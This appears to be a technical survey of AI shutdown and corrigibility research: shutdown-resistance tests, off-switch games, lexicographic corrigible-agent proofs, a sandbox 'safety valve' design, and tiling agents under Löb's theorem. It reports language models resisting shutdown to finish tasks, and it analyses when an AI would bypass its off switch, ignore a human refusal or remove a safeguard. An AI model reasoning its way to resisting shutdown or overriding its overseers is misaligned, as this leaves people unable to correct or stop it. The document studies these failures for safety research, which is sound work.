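Caution about fake instructions thus probably explains much of the apparent resistance, but not all of it. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing the task first as their reason. Others gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

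These results can't refute the theorems, since a model that complies may not meet their conditions, or may prefer to comply. Resistance doesn't confirm that a model meets the conditions either, because it may also resist if it distrusts a message or misreads its instructions. *ShutdownMod* mostly doesn't test the theorems, because shutdown in its setup depends on the model obeying. In Thornley's model, pressing the button always shuts the agent down, so the only open question is whether the agent interferes with the button.

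Researchers can test some of the conditions directly. An agent with a preference in Thornley's sense makes the same choice every time, so a model that resists in 70% of its answers to the same prompt lacks such a preference. Resistance rates pooled over many tasks can't show this. The order effects that spoiled the earlier language-model results also suggest a lack of preference, because those models' choices depended on something other than the lotteries offered.

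The best evidence that the conditions sometimes roughly hold comes from the untrained models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They gave something up to delay shutdown in 80 to 99% of answers when this raised the expected score, and in only 1 to 6% when it lowered the score. So when a question states all the probabilities and scores, these models behave much like the agents in the theorems. A model in the middle of a coding task is not given such numbers and may not be comparing lotteries at all.

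## Off-switch games and provably corrigible agents

Thorstad suggests that a shutdown request can change what an agent believes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which predates Thornley's theorems, gives a formal version of this idea. It describes a robot that wants whatever a certain person wants but isn't sure what that is, and proves that, under some conditions, the robot will leave its off switch alone. This is a possibility result, a theorem that something meeting stated conditions has a desired property. Much of the later work is about how easily the conditions fail.

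### Why an uncertain robot defers

The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. It can act immediately, bypassing the off switch, or switch itself off, which has utility 0. It can also defer, proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U and, if rational, allows the action exactly when U is at least 0.

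Deferring to such a human produces max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. This is never less than U and never less than 0, so on average deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, deferring to the human is strictly better than acting, because the human blocks harmful actions, and strictly better than switching off, because the human allows good ones.

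Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. A human who never errs blocks the action when it is harmful, so deferring is worth 9. But if the human gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, deferring is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, and the robot acts without asking. It stops deferring once the error rate passes 2/11, or about 18%.

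Most of the loss in the value of deferring comes from the human refusing good actions. If the human never allowed the harmful action but refused the good one 30% of the time, deferring would still be worth only 6.3. An overcautious human therefore gives this robot a reason to bypass the switch.

A robot that is certain the action is good has that reason whenever the human might refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that deferring beats the best alternative by

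Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow U. The second is the utility that would be lost if overrides were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic.

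Designers can't simply make the robot extremely uncertain, because it would then choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their model the robot can learn about U only from the human. If the robot in the example could disable its switch, find out U for itself and then decide, doing so would be worth 9, while deferring to a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 7.9.

### Wrong models, misleading answers and private information

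The theorem assumes that the truth is among the possibilities the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption fails. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates +54 where the true value is −50. The faulty robot may well take the human's order into account, but whatever it learns, it values the risky action at 2 or more, so it ignores an order to shut down. The resulting loss is 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the human can gain from all the other cases.

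The human does better with an override that the robot can't refuse. Ordering the safe action, then shutting down any robot that disobeys, is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will bypass the override if it can find a way. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, ideally with rigorously verified code, that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong. A proof checker is well suited to verifying such a module, but ensuring that the robot has no incentive to remove it is much harder.

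Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that even a robot without bugs might not defer, partly because it might not value learning. Good (1967) proved that free information never makes an expected utility maximizer worse off on average, provided it is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will do so correctly. Agents that pay special attention to the worst case can also have reason to avoid information.

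Neth's other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. In one example, an assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2% in her answers is enough to make booking without asking the better choice. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves, so a rate that high is plausible.

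The assistant has reason to hear Alice's answer, but Neth points out that hearing an answer is different from being bound by it. In the earlier example, with a 30% error rate, the action is still worth about 3.8 on average after the human has refused it, so a robot free to ignore the refusal would do so. This may be rational if the robot's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the robot is uncertain by design because nobody knows how to write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior is presumably just as hard.

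Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe another reason people can appear to make errors. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually make people choose between two answers, even if the people can't compare them. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose differently on different days, and will look less reliable to the AI than they are.

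All this concerns human mistakes. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a perfectly rational human isn't enough either if the AI has private information. In their example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

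| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best joint policy, the assistant acts without asking half the time.

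If the human knows everything the assistant knows, always asking is among the best policies. But giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant from Garber and colleagues, the assistant asks less often when the human is told the exact version number. Letting the assistant send one more kind of message can have the same effect. These policies maximize the shared payoff, so they are bad only to the extent that the payoff leaves out something people care about, as it often will. A coding agent that has read an entire codebase has far more private information than this assistant.

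### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) lists as one that doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences. The assistant plays a version of Garber and colleagues' game in which it can also send messages. It has five separate utility functions, or "heads":

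1. Deference is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts or switches itself off.
2. Switch access is 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as before, and negative otherwise.
3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant writes is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact is 0 if the assistant's ability to achieve a set of unrelated goals hasn't changed, and as low as −1 otherwise.
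5. Task utility lies between −B and B.

The assistant maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, with weights in decreasing order. Nayebi calls this lexicographic, meaning that a higher head always takes priority over a lower one. The weights have to satisfy three further conditions, where c is the size of the smallest non-zero impact penalty:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

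With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 100, 60, 50, 40 and 1 satisfy all three.

The one-round theorem is that an optimal assistant always waits, preserves the switch, writes only true messages and has no impact on the unrelated goals. Subject to those conditions, it does its task as well as possible. To prove that it waits, Nayebi takes any policy that sometimes does something else and replaces those actions with waiting. With these weights, every replacement gains at least 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 58, so the original policy wasn't optimal.

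This part of the proof holds regardless of what the human knows or how irrational they are, which is an advantage over the off-switch game. The result is hardly surprising, since waiting earns the assistant more than anything else could. Waiting also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Nayebi gives the example of an overseer who approves everything, including an action worth −2.

The truthfulness part isn't quite right as stated. Nayebi's proof replaces every false message with a true one, but the assistant may not know which messages are true. Suppose an operator will approve a harmless action worth 1 only if the assistant states that a backup has finished, and the assistant is 99.5% sure that it has. Making the statement lowers the expected truthfulness score by 50 × 2 × 0.005 = 0.5 but gains 1, so the optimal assistant makes the statement, which is false one time in 200. The part about impact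 has a similar gap, because the impact can depend on the human's reply.

Finite weights give one head priority over another only when the results are certain. When probabilities are small, the assistant trades the heads off against each other. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by making shutdown instructions infinitely more important than the task. For truthfulness, a simpler fix is to count a message as true if it follows from what the assistant has observed.

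The low-impact head could also make the assistant nearly useless. Even the smallest penalty outweighs any reward from the task, so the assistant would prefer the human to refuse any action that measurably affects the unrelated goals. The designer's choice of those goals therefore matters a great deal, and the theorem doesn't specify which to choose.

### Errors in learning and planning

A trained system would have only learned approximations of the heads, and would maximize them imperfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total utility over all possible histories. Let ε_ctrl be how far the assistant's policy falls short of the best one. Nayebi proves that in one round

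Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) · (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where failure means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having a forbidden impact. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the least that the assistant gains by correcting a failure to wait, a lie or an impact. They are 58, 58 and 2 with the weights above, so the sum in brackets is about 0.53. To keep the probability of failure below 1% with perfect planning, the total utility has to be accurate to within 0.0047. But the total includes 100 times the deference score, so an error of 0.00005 in that score uses up the whole allowance.

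The multi-step theorem covers T rounds, with later rewards discounted by γ per round. It also covers copies that the assistant creates, provided they inherit the same heads. The bound becomes

Pr(failure) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) · Σⱼ 1/(Δⱼ − ε₀) · (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻⁽ᵀ⁻¹⁾)

The new term ε₀ = 2B_max · γ/(1 − γ) covers the case where correcting a failure now makes every later round worse. B_max is the largest possible reward in one round, α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. Each margin has to exceed ε₀.

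That is very hard to arrange. The impact margin Δ₃ is always less than α₄. The conditions on the weights make B_max more than 4.5α₄, so ε₀ is more than 9α₄ · γ/(1 − γ), and Δ₃ can exceed it only if γ is below 1/10. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, apparently by raising α₄ without also raising the weights that must exceed it. For larger γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. Even then, no margin can exceed the full range of one round's reward, so this proof can't work for γ of 1/2 or more. An agent with γ = 1/10 gives almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step or two, so it is a poor model of a system that works on a project for hours.

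The last factor also grows extremely fast. With γ = 1/10 it is about 1.1 billion after ten rounds, and a smaller γ makes it larger. It grows this fast because a failure in round ten barely reduces the discounted total, so a policy can be nearly optimal overall and still fail in that round. If the theorem instead required the policy to be nearly optimal from every round onward, the bound should grow roughly in proportion to the number of rounds.

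The multi-step guarantee of net benefit to the human is even weaker. It requires the worst expected task utility on safe histories to be at least B, the highest possible task utility, and even then the permitted error is zero.

### What someone would have to measure

Nayebi suggests a stand-in for each head in a language model. For example, the probability of producing a stop token could measure deference, and checking claims against retrieved documents could measure truthfulness. The ordinary score from human feedback would serve as task utility. To apply the theorem, a developer would need to know how much each stand-in can differ from the quantity it replaces. These differences could be large. For example, a model can produce a stop token just after starting a background process.

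The developer would also need an upper bound on the planning error, which is the difference between the model's total utility and the highest achievable. Finding a policy better than the model's gives only a lower bound.

The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, which researchers can estimate from a sample. The theorems make the much stronger assumption that the error stays within a limit in every possible history. Suppose the learned deference score is perfect except in one situation in a million, where it is +1 instead of −1. Its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the error in that situation is 2, or 200 after weighting, which is more than 40,000 times the allowance in the example.

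Rare errors matter more than their frequency suggests because the agent looks for high scores. If it compares 1,000 plans, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongly high score, there is a 63% chance that at least one has such a score, and the agent will tend to pick that one. Averaging over randomly chosen plans would hardly reveal the problem.

Any average also depends on which situations are sampled. The sample should reflect the situations the deployed agent will encounter, including those it causes itself. It should include shutdown requests when a long task is nearly finished, and requests from operators who are mistaken. The choice of tasks alone made a large difference in the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues. Nayebi acknowledges that the proposed measures of truthfulness and impact work for chat-length interactions, and that agents working for hours will need richer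 data.

### Limits on verification

Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent is corrigible, so checking agents directly is not a general alternative to using the heads. Given any program, the proof constructs an agent that misbehaves exactly when that program finishes running. A checker that worked for every agent and environment could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible. Some particular agents can still be verified easily, such as one that never does anything.

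Nayebi also argues that safety over a limited number of steps can be checked efficiently. An agent counts as safe only if its probability of misbehaving is exactly zero, but the proposed test runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs would normally pass. A stricter threshold would help, but no number of clean runs can show that the probability is zero rather than very small.

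### An AI with the goal of being shut down

Nayebi's deference head penalizes an assistant for switching itself off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), which builds on earlier work including Goldstein and Robinson's, proposes nearly the opposite. The AI's primary goal is to be shut down. Its secondary goal is useful work, which it pursues only if it can't achieve the first.

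The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes. The outer one is as strong as possible, and the inner one is deliberately weak. Between them is a button that shuts the AI down. The designers make sure that any capability they consider dangerous also lets the AI escape the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted web access, for example, they can set up a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. An AI too weak to escape the inner sandbox settles for useful work, while one that becomes too capable escapes and turns itself off.

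Conitzer states an informal theorem that people following this plan will never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of capability there is a lower one such that:

- an AI at or above the lower level can escape the inner sandbox;
- people will test an AI between the two levels before they build anything stronger;
- that AI will immediately escape and press the button;
- people will then stop building stronger AIs.

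The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions, and Conitzer offers the theorem mainly to make them explicit. The first assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability, and the second rules out sudden jumps. Researchers could partly test the third now by giving current models this goal in a sandbox with a known way out. But a model trained to complete every task might delay its shutdown until it finished the work, and a more capable one might have acquired other goals in training. It might also shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AIs to make sure it stayed off.

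Unlike the off-switch game, this plan doesn't need a human to judge when the AI should be off. Designers can also use other methods to make the secondary goal as safe as possible. If the AI doesn't find the button for years, people may come to depend on the AI, and it could then shut down when they need it most. The plan's weakest assumption is probably that people will stop after a shutdown. A company would be under pressure to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the AI, and if it did so without first finding out how the AI had escaped, the shutdown would have been pointless.

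## Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

Nayebi's multi-step theorem covers copies that an assistant creates, provided they inherit its heads. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands. Researchers who work on tiling agents study when an agent would choose to pass such a property on. A property tiles if an agent that has it would have no reason to remove it from itself or leave it out of a successor. The name comes from floor tiles, because the property should repeat over time the way a tile pattern repeats across a floor.

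The first work on this concerned idealized agents that act only on proofs. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) described an agent that takes an action only after proving it safe, and asked whether it could build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, even though the agent already acts on proofs of this kind.

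### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Numbers can encode proofs, so T can express statements about its own proofs. Write □φ for "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove that φ is true if T proves it only when T can prove φ itself. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, which was then open. A theory that proved the plausible claim that the hypothesis is true if provable would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

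The proof needs three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence ψ that refers to itself, with ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Gödel's method of encoding sentences as numbers produces such a sentence for any φ. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, gives a derivation in twelve lines, which shortens to seven. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves:

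1. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from the definition of ψ
2. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), by the second fact
3. □ψ → □φ, because □ψ implies □□ψ
4. □ψ → φ, by the supposition
5. ψ, because ψ is equivalent to line 4
6. □ψ, because T has just proved ψ
7. φ, from lines 4 and 6

If φ is "0 = 1", then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. A theory that proved its own consistency would therefore prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

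### From the theorem to the obstacle

Suppose a parent and its successor both use the formal theory T, and write S(b) for "action b is safe". The parent has read the successor's code, so it knows that the successor takes b only after finding a proof of S(b) in T. If the successor takes b, then, the parent can conclude □S(b), which means that S(b) is provable in T. To approve the successor, the parent has to conclude S(b) itself. That requires □S(b) → S(b), which by Löb's theorem T proves only for actions it can already prove safe.

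The parent could still prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance. But a successor is worth building largely because it will find good actions that the parent hasn't thought of. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that the parent be able to approve a successor without predicting what it will do. They call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

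A stronger theory provides the missing step. Let T₁ be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but that successor can approve only agents with a theory weaker than T. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) states that what an agent's theory can prove must be a proper subset of what its parent's theory can prove. A line of agents that starts with T₅ reaches T after five generations. Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't help, because the first successor has to use some finite level, and each later successor has to use a lower one.

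The successors also lose real mathematical ability. Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of whole numbers always come back down to zero, even though they can grow enormously first. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of whole numbers, proves this for any particular starting number but can't prove it for all of them at once. It can prove the full theorem when given added axioms stating that its proofs are correct.

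### A bot that rejects its own copy

Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* shows the obstacle in a small case. Someone asks a bot either whether it wants chocolate or whether it accepts another bot, Y, as its successor. The bot should take the chocolate and accept many different bots as successors, but every later bot in the line must also take the chocolate.

Call a bot good if, in every finite chain of accepted successors that starts with it, every bot takes the chocolate. The natural design is a bot that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. This bot is good if every Y it accepts is good, so

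good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

To accept its own copy, the bot needs a proof of the right-hand side. Let Y be a bot that always refuses chocolate. T can prove that this Y isn't good, so for this Y the right-hand side is equivalent to "T does not prove a contradiction". T can't prove that, so the bot rejects its own copy.

Payor then changes the definition, using an idea that someone else had suggested years earlier. Call a bot good* if it takes the chocolate and, whenever it accepts a successor Y, T proves that Y is good*. (The definition refers to itself, but only inside "T proves", which Gödel's method allows.) The new bot takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good*. Then

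good*(NewBot) ↔ for every Y, □good*(Y) → □good*(Y).

The right-hand side is trivially true, so the new bot accepts its copy. It also accepts the old bot and every successor the old bot would have accepted. A reader realized that, by Löb's theorem, all properties that fit the definition of good* are provably equivalent, so bots would not reject each other for using different ones.

The bot still can't prove that its line will always take the chocolate. It proves only that each successor will come with a proof. Concluding that the line will take the chocolate also requires assuming that T's proofs are correct, and the designer makes that assumption instead of the bot. The design is also brittle. Suppose a successor accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good*. This successor is just as safe if T is sound, but the bot rejects it because approving it would require T to prove □□good*(Y)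 → □good*(Y) for every Y.

Making agents trust their successors for no reason would be a bad fix, because such agents can put off tasks forever. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this problem, known as the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button on some day, and any day will do. If it assumes that its future self will press the button, it can leave it alone today. It can reason the same way every day and never press the button.

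### Theories that trust themselves, at a price

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which agents can keep trusting their successors indefinitely. One uses an infinite series of theories, each of which assumes that the next theory's proofs are correct but doesn't assume this of its own. In the simplest version, the bottom theory can show that all its proofs also work in the next theory. It can then conclude that they are correct, which makes it inconsistent. To prevent this, theory number n assumes the next theory's proofs are correct only if n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, every number passes this check, but the bottom theory can prove this only for particular numbers, not for all of them at once. It therefore can't show that all its proofs work in the next theory. However, it can prove that some number fails the check,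 so an agent using it believes that set theory is inconsistent.

The other construction adds a symbol κ for a whole number about which the theory has no information. Under a new axiom, if κ is positive, anything the theory proves is true when κ is replaced by κ − 1. When a successor proves an action safe for κ steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, the designer knows that the line of successors is safe for any finite number of steps. The agent can't reach this conclusion because it can't prove that κ is positive. It is also unclear what fact about the world κ would represent. These constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but neither construction is a plausible design for an agent.

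*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) leaves the theory's proofs alone and changes what permits the machine to act. Suppose the machine may act once it has proved A. If an assistant that uses the same theory reports having proved A, the machine still has to check the assistant's proof line by line. Letting a proof of □A permit the action too would remove the need for this check. But the machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either half, and then it couldn't act even though each half would permit the action.

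Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect justification. The extended theory can infer "A is assertible" from A, and it proves that all its own theorems are assertible. Either half of "A or □A" therefore implies that A is assertible, so a machine that may act on assertible statements can act on A.

The theory has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", and no principle that every statement either is or isn't assertible. With either one, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would cause trouble. Weaver proves that, with these restrictions, if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a statement is assertible, or that it is assertible that such a statement is assertible, and so on.

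This still doesn't give a parent quite the same permission as its successor. If the successor acts because b's safety is assertible, the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that b's safety is assertible. Each generation adds another "it is assertible that", and no rule removes it, so the agents must be allowed to act on statements with many such layers.

### Short proofs and modest believers

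Real agents have limited time, but limiting their search to proofs of a certain length doesn't by itself avoid Löb's theorem. For any fixed limit, T can prove that if φ has a proof within that limit, then φ is true, if only by checking every string of symbols up to that length. But Critch rules out a single argument that covers every limit. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose T proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. If f grows fast enough, T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

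The same result makes cooperation possible between programs that can read each other's code. In Critch's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two copies of FairBot cooperate when k is large, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from the bounded theorem, because a short enough proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and without a hint all of them got it wrong at first.

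*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have machine-checked cooperation of this kind. Critch's proof made four assumptions about how efficiently proofs can be written and checked in the theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a specific proof system where it doesn't have to assume any of them. That removes some doubt about the theorem, but the theorem still wouldn't apply to a company's negotiating agent unless the agent searched for proofs about its opponent.

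Ahrenbach considers logics of knowledge and belief, where □φ means that an agent knows or believes φ. Several standard ones meet the conditions for Löb's theorem once the agent can reason about self-referential sentences. The usual logic of knowledge also has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. This axiom is the "if" part of Löb's theorem, so the agent knows everything, including falsehoods. The usual logic of belief has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent does believe one.

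Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid this. He regards self-reference and the two most basic rules as fixed, so the natural condition to give up is □A → □□A, which means that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. People plausibly violate this condition all the time, but an agent that searches for proofs in T can't give it up, because it is a fact of arithmetic that a proof can be checked and that T can prove the check succeeds. These logics may describe human belief better, but they don't help the parent approve its successor.

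### Probabilities instead of proofs

Replacing proof with probability is probably the approach that gives up the least. Standard probability theory doesn't work unmodified, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops that assumption. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities work like prices in a market where traders bet on the statements, and they must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

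Logical inductors have many good properties, including a form of self-trust. If a logical inductor learns that its future self will assign probability p to a statement, its own probability for the statement also approaches p. So it defers to its future self without having proved that its future self is right.

Self-referential sentences cause fewer problems here because a probability can lie between 0 and 1. One example is a series of sentences, one for each day, of the form "today's probability for this sentence is below 1/2". If the probability were clearly below 1/2, the sentence would be true and a trader could profit by buying it. If the probability were clearly above 1/2, the sentence would be false and a trader could profit by selling it. The probabilities therefore approach 1/2.

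All these guarantees hold only in the limit. An inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, and the theory doesn't bound how long they take to become reliable, so a designer can't use it to decide whether to trust a particular decision. Logical inductors are also far too slow to run on real problems.

### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) contains the most developed recent results. It covers agents that maximize expected utility instead of searching for proofs. These agents use updateless decision theory, which means that in each situation they do what they would have wanted to commit to before they learned which situation they were in.

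The paper explains why with a thought experiment. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. An ordinary expected utility maximizer refuses to pay once the coin has landed heads, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent pays even after seeing heads, so it has no need to modify itself.

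In the main theorem, the agent chooses its response to each situation separately, and a self-modification is an action that also fixes its response to one other situation. The theorem is that no self-modification is strictly better, by the agent's own estimate, than the best ordinary action. It has five assumptions:

- **Limited self-modification:** each modification fixes exactly one other response, and can't force further modifications.
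- **Fairness:** the world rewards what the agent does, not how it came to do it. Fixing a response is worth the same as only pretending to fix it and then giving that response anyway.
- **Action coordination:** the agent is certain that its best response in the other situation, considered alone, is also part of the best pair of responses.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure:** the agent knows that it will choose by maximizing expected utility.
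- **Faith in joint argmax:** the agent values "whatever maximizing turns out to pick" at least as highly as the best specific option.

To see why coordination matters, suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, its best choice now is red, but it would get $5 more if it could set both choices to green.

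Faith in joint argmax is the least realistic assumption. It requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how good its future self's choice will be, though not what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Suppose the agent values a particular evening action at 10, but values "whatever I choose this evening" at only 9 because its later calculation might miss that action. It would then expect to gain 1 by fixing the action in the morning. The assumption rules this case out, and Demski and colleagues acknowledge that it almost violates the Vingean principle.

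A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about the value by up to ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error doesn't grow, and no self-modification can look more than ε better than the best ordinary action. In the example, ε is 1. The note then considers an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under further conditions, its average error and the average appeal of self-modification both tend to zero. Errors about coordination and about the agent's own decision procedure also average out.

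An average error that tends to zero still allows large errors in rare rounds. If the error is 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the average after 10,000 rounds is only 0.01, but the agent has made 100 large errors and will keep making them. That is fine for most repeated choices, but not for permanently removing a safeguard, because a single error there can't be undone.

The note also has to replace what it relaxes with one of three other assumptions. The first is that the probability of the agent responding in a given way in one situation doesn't depend on its response in another. The second is weaker, but gives tiling only among a limited set of policies, which may not include the best one. The third is that the agent commits to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. It never has to carry out an irreversible self-modification,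 because the fairness assumption implies that it can learn the same thing by pretending to. But it does have to try disastrous combinations of ordinary actions, and an agent that gets only one chance at a decision can't explore at all.

Neither result covers the case that matters most for AI development, a successor that learns and estimates values in its own way. The note lists this as an open question. Also, a theorem that an agent has no strict preference for modifying itself doesn't rule out self-modification when the agent is indifferent.

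### Does the obstacle matter for trained networks?

Developers choose a trained network's successor, with help from AI systems that write training code, run experiments and grade the results. The work on tiling agents is therefore relevant to these networks only if some of it still applies when successors aren't chosen by searching for proofs.

There is a reasonable argument that the main problem does apply to real AI systems. A system that helps to approve a more capable one can't follow all of the new system's reasoning, and the abilities it uses to judge that reasoning may have the same flaws. An agent's motive to modify itself doesn't depend on formal logic either. The agent in the coin example would modify itself because doing so has a higher expected value, and a network that pursued a goal would have the same reason to remove a safeguard that got in its way. *The Self-Improvement Problem*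 (2026) adds a limit much like the one Nayebi proved for corrigibility: no program can correctly certify, for every system and every proposed change, whether the change is an improvement. But the paper also finds that this limit doesn't apply when the set of proposals is finite and the evaluation is bounded.

The Löbian obstacle seems to be largely a feature of the formalism. It depends on the assumption that an agent acts only on proofs, which trained networks don't satisfy, and it disappears when an agent acts on expected value instead. Hibbard argued early on that proofs wouldn't make an agent more reliable, since any proof about the real world starts from assumed probabilities and is no more certain than a statistical estimate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which studies heuristic arguments that fall short of proof, reaches a similar view. Löb's theorem doesn't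 seem to apply to an estimator that uses such arguments, so the estimator could plausibly trust itself, although nobody yet knows how to build a good one. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the obstacle to language models that improve themselves, but settles for approximate trust in successors over a limited period.

Researchers could help settle this by showing a model two candidate successors with equally good test records, one weaker than the model and one at least as capable. An agent subject to the Löbian obstacle would approve only the weaker one. If the model's approval depends only on the test records, the obstacle is of little use for understanding the model.

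Researchers could also test the assumption about future choices. On hard problems, they could let a model either commit to an answer now or accept a small penalty to decide after more thought. How often its later answers are right determines how much the delay is worth. A model that consistently undervalues its later choices has the kind of error that the 2026 note calls ε, and researchers could measure whether this error shrinks with experience.

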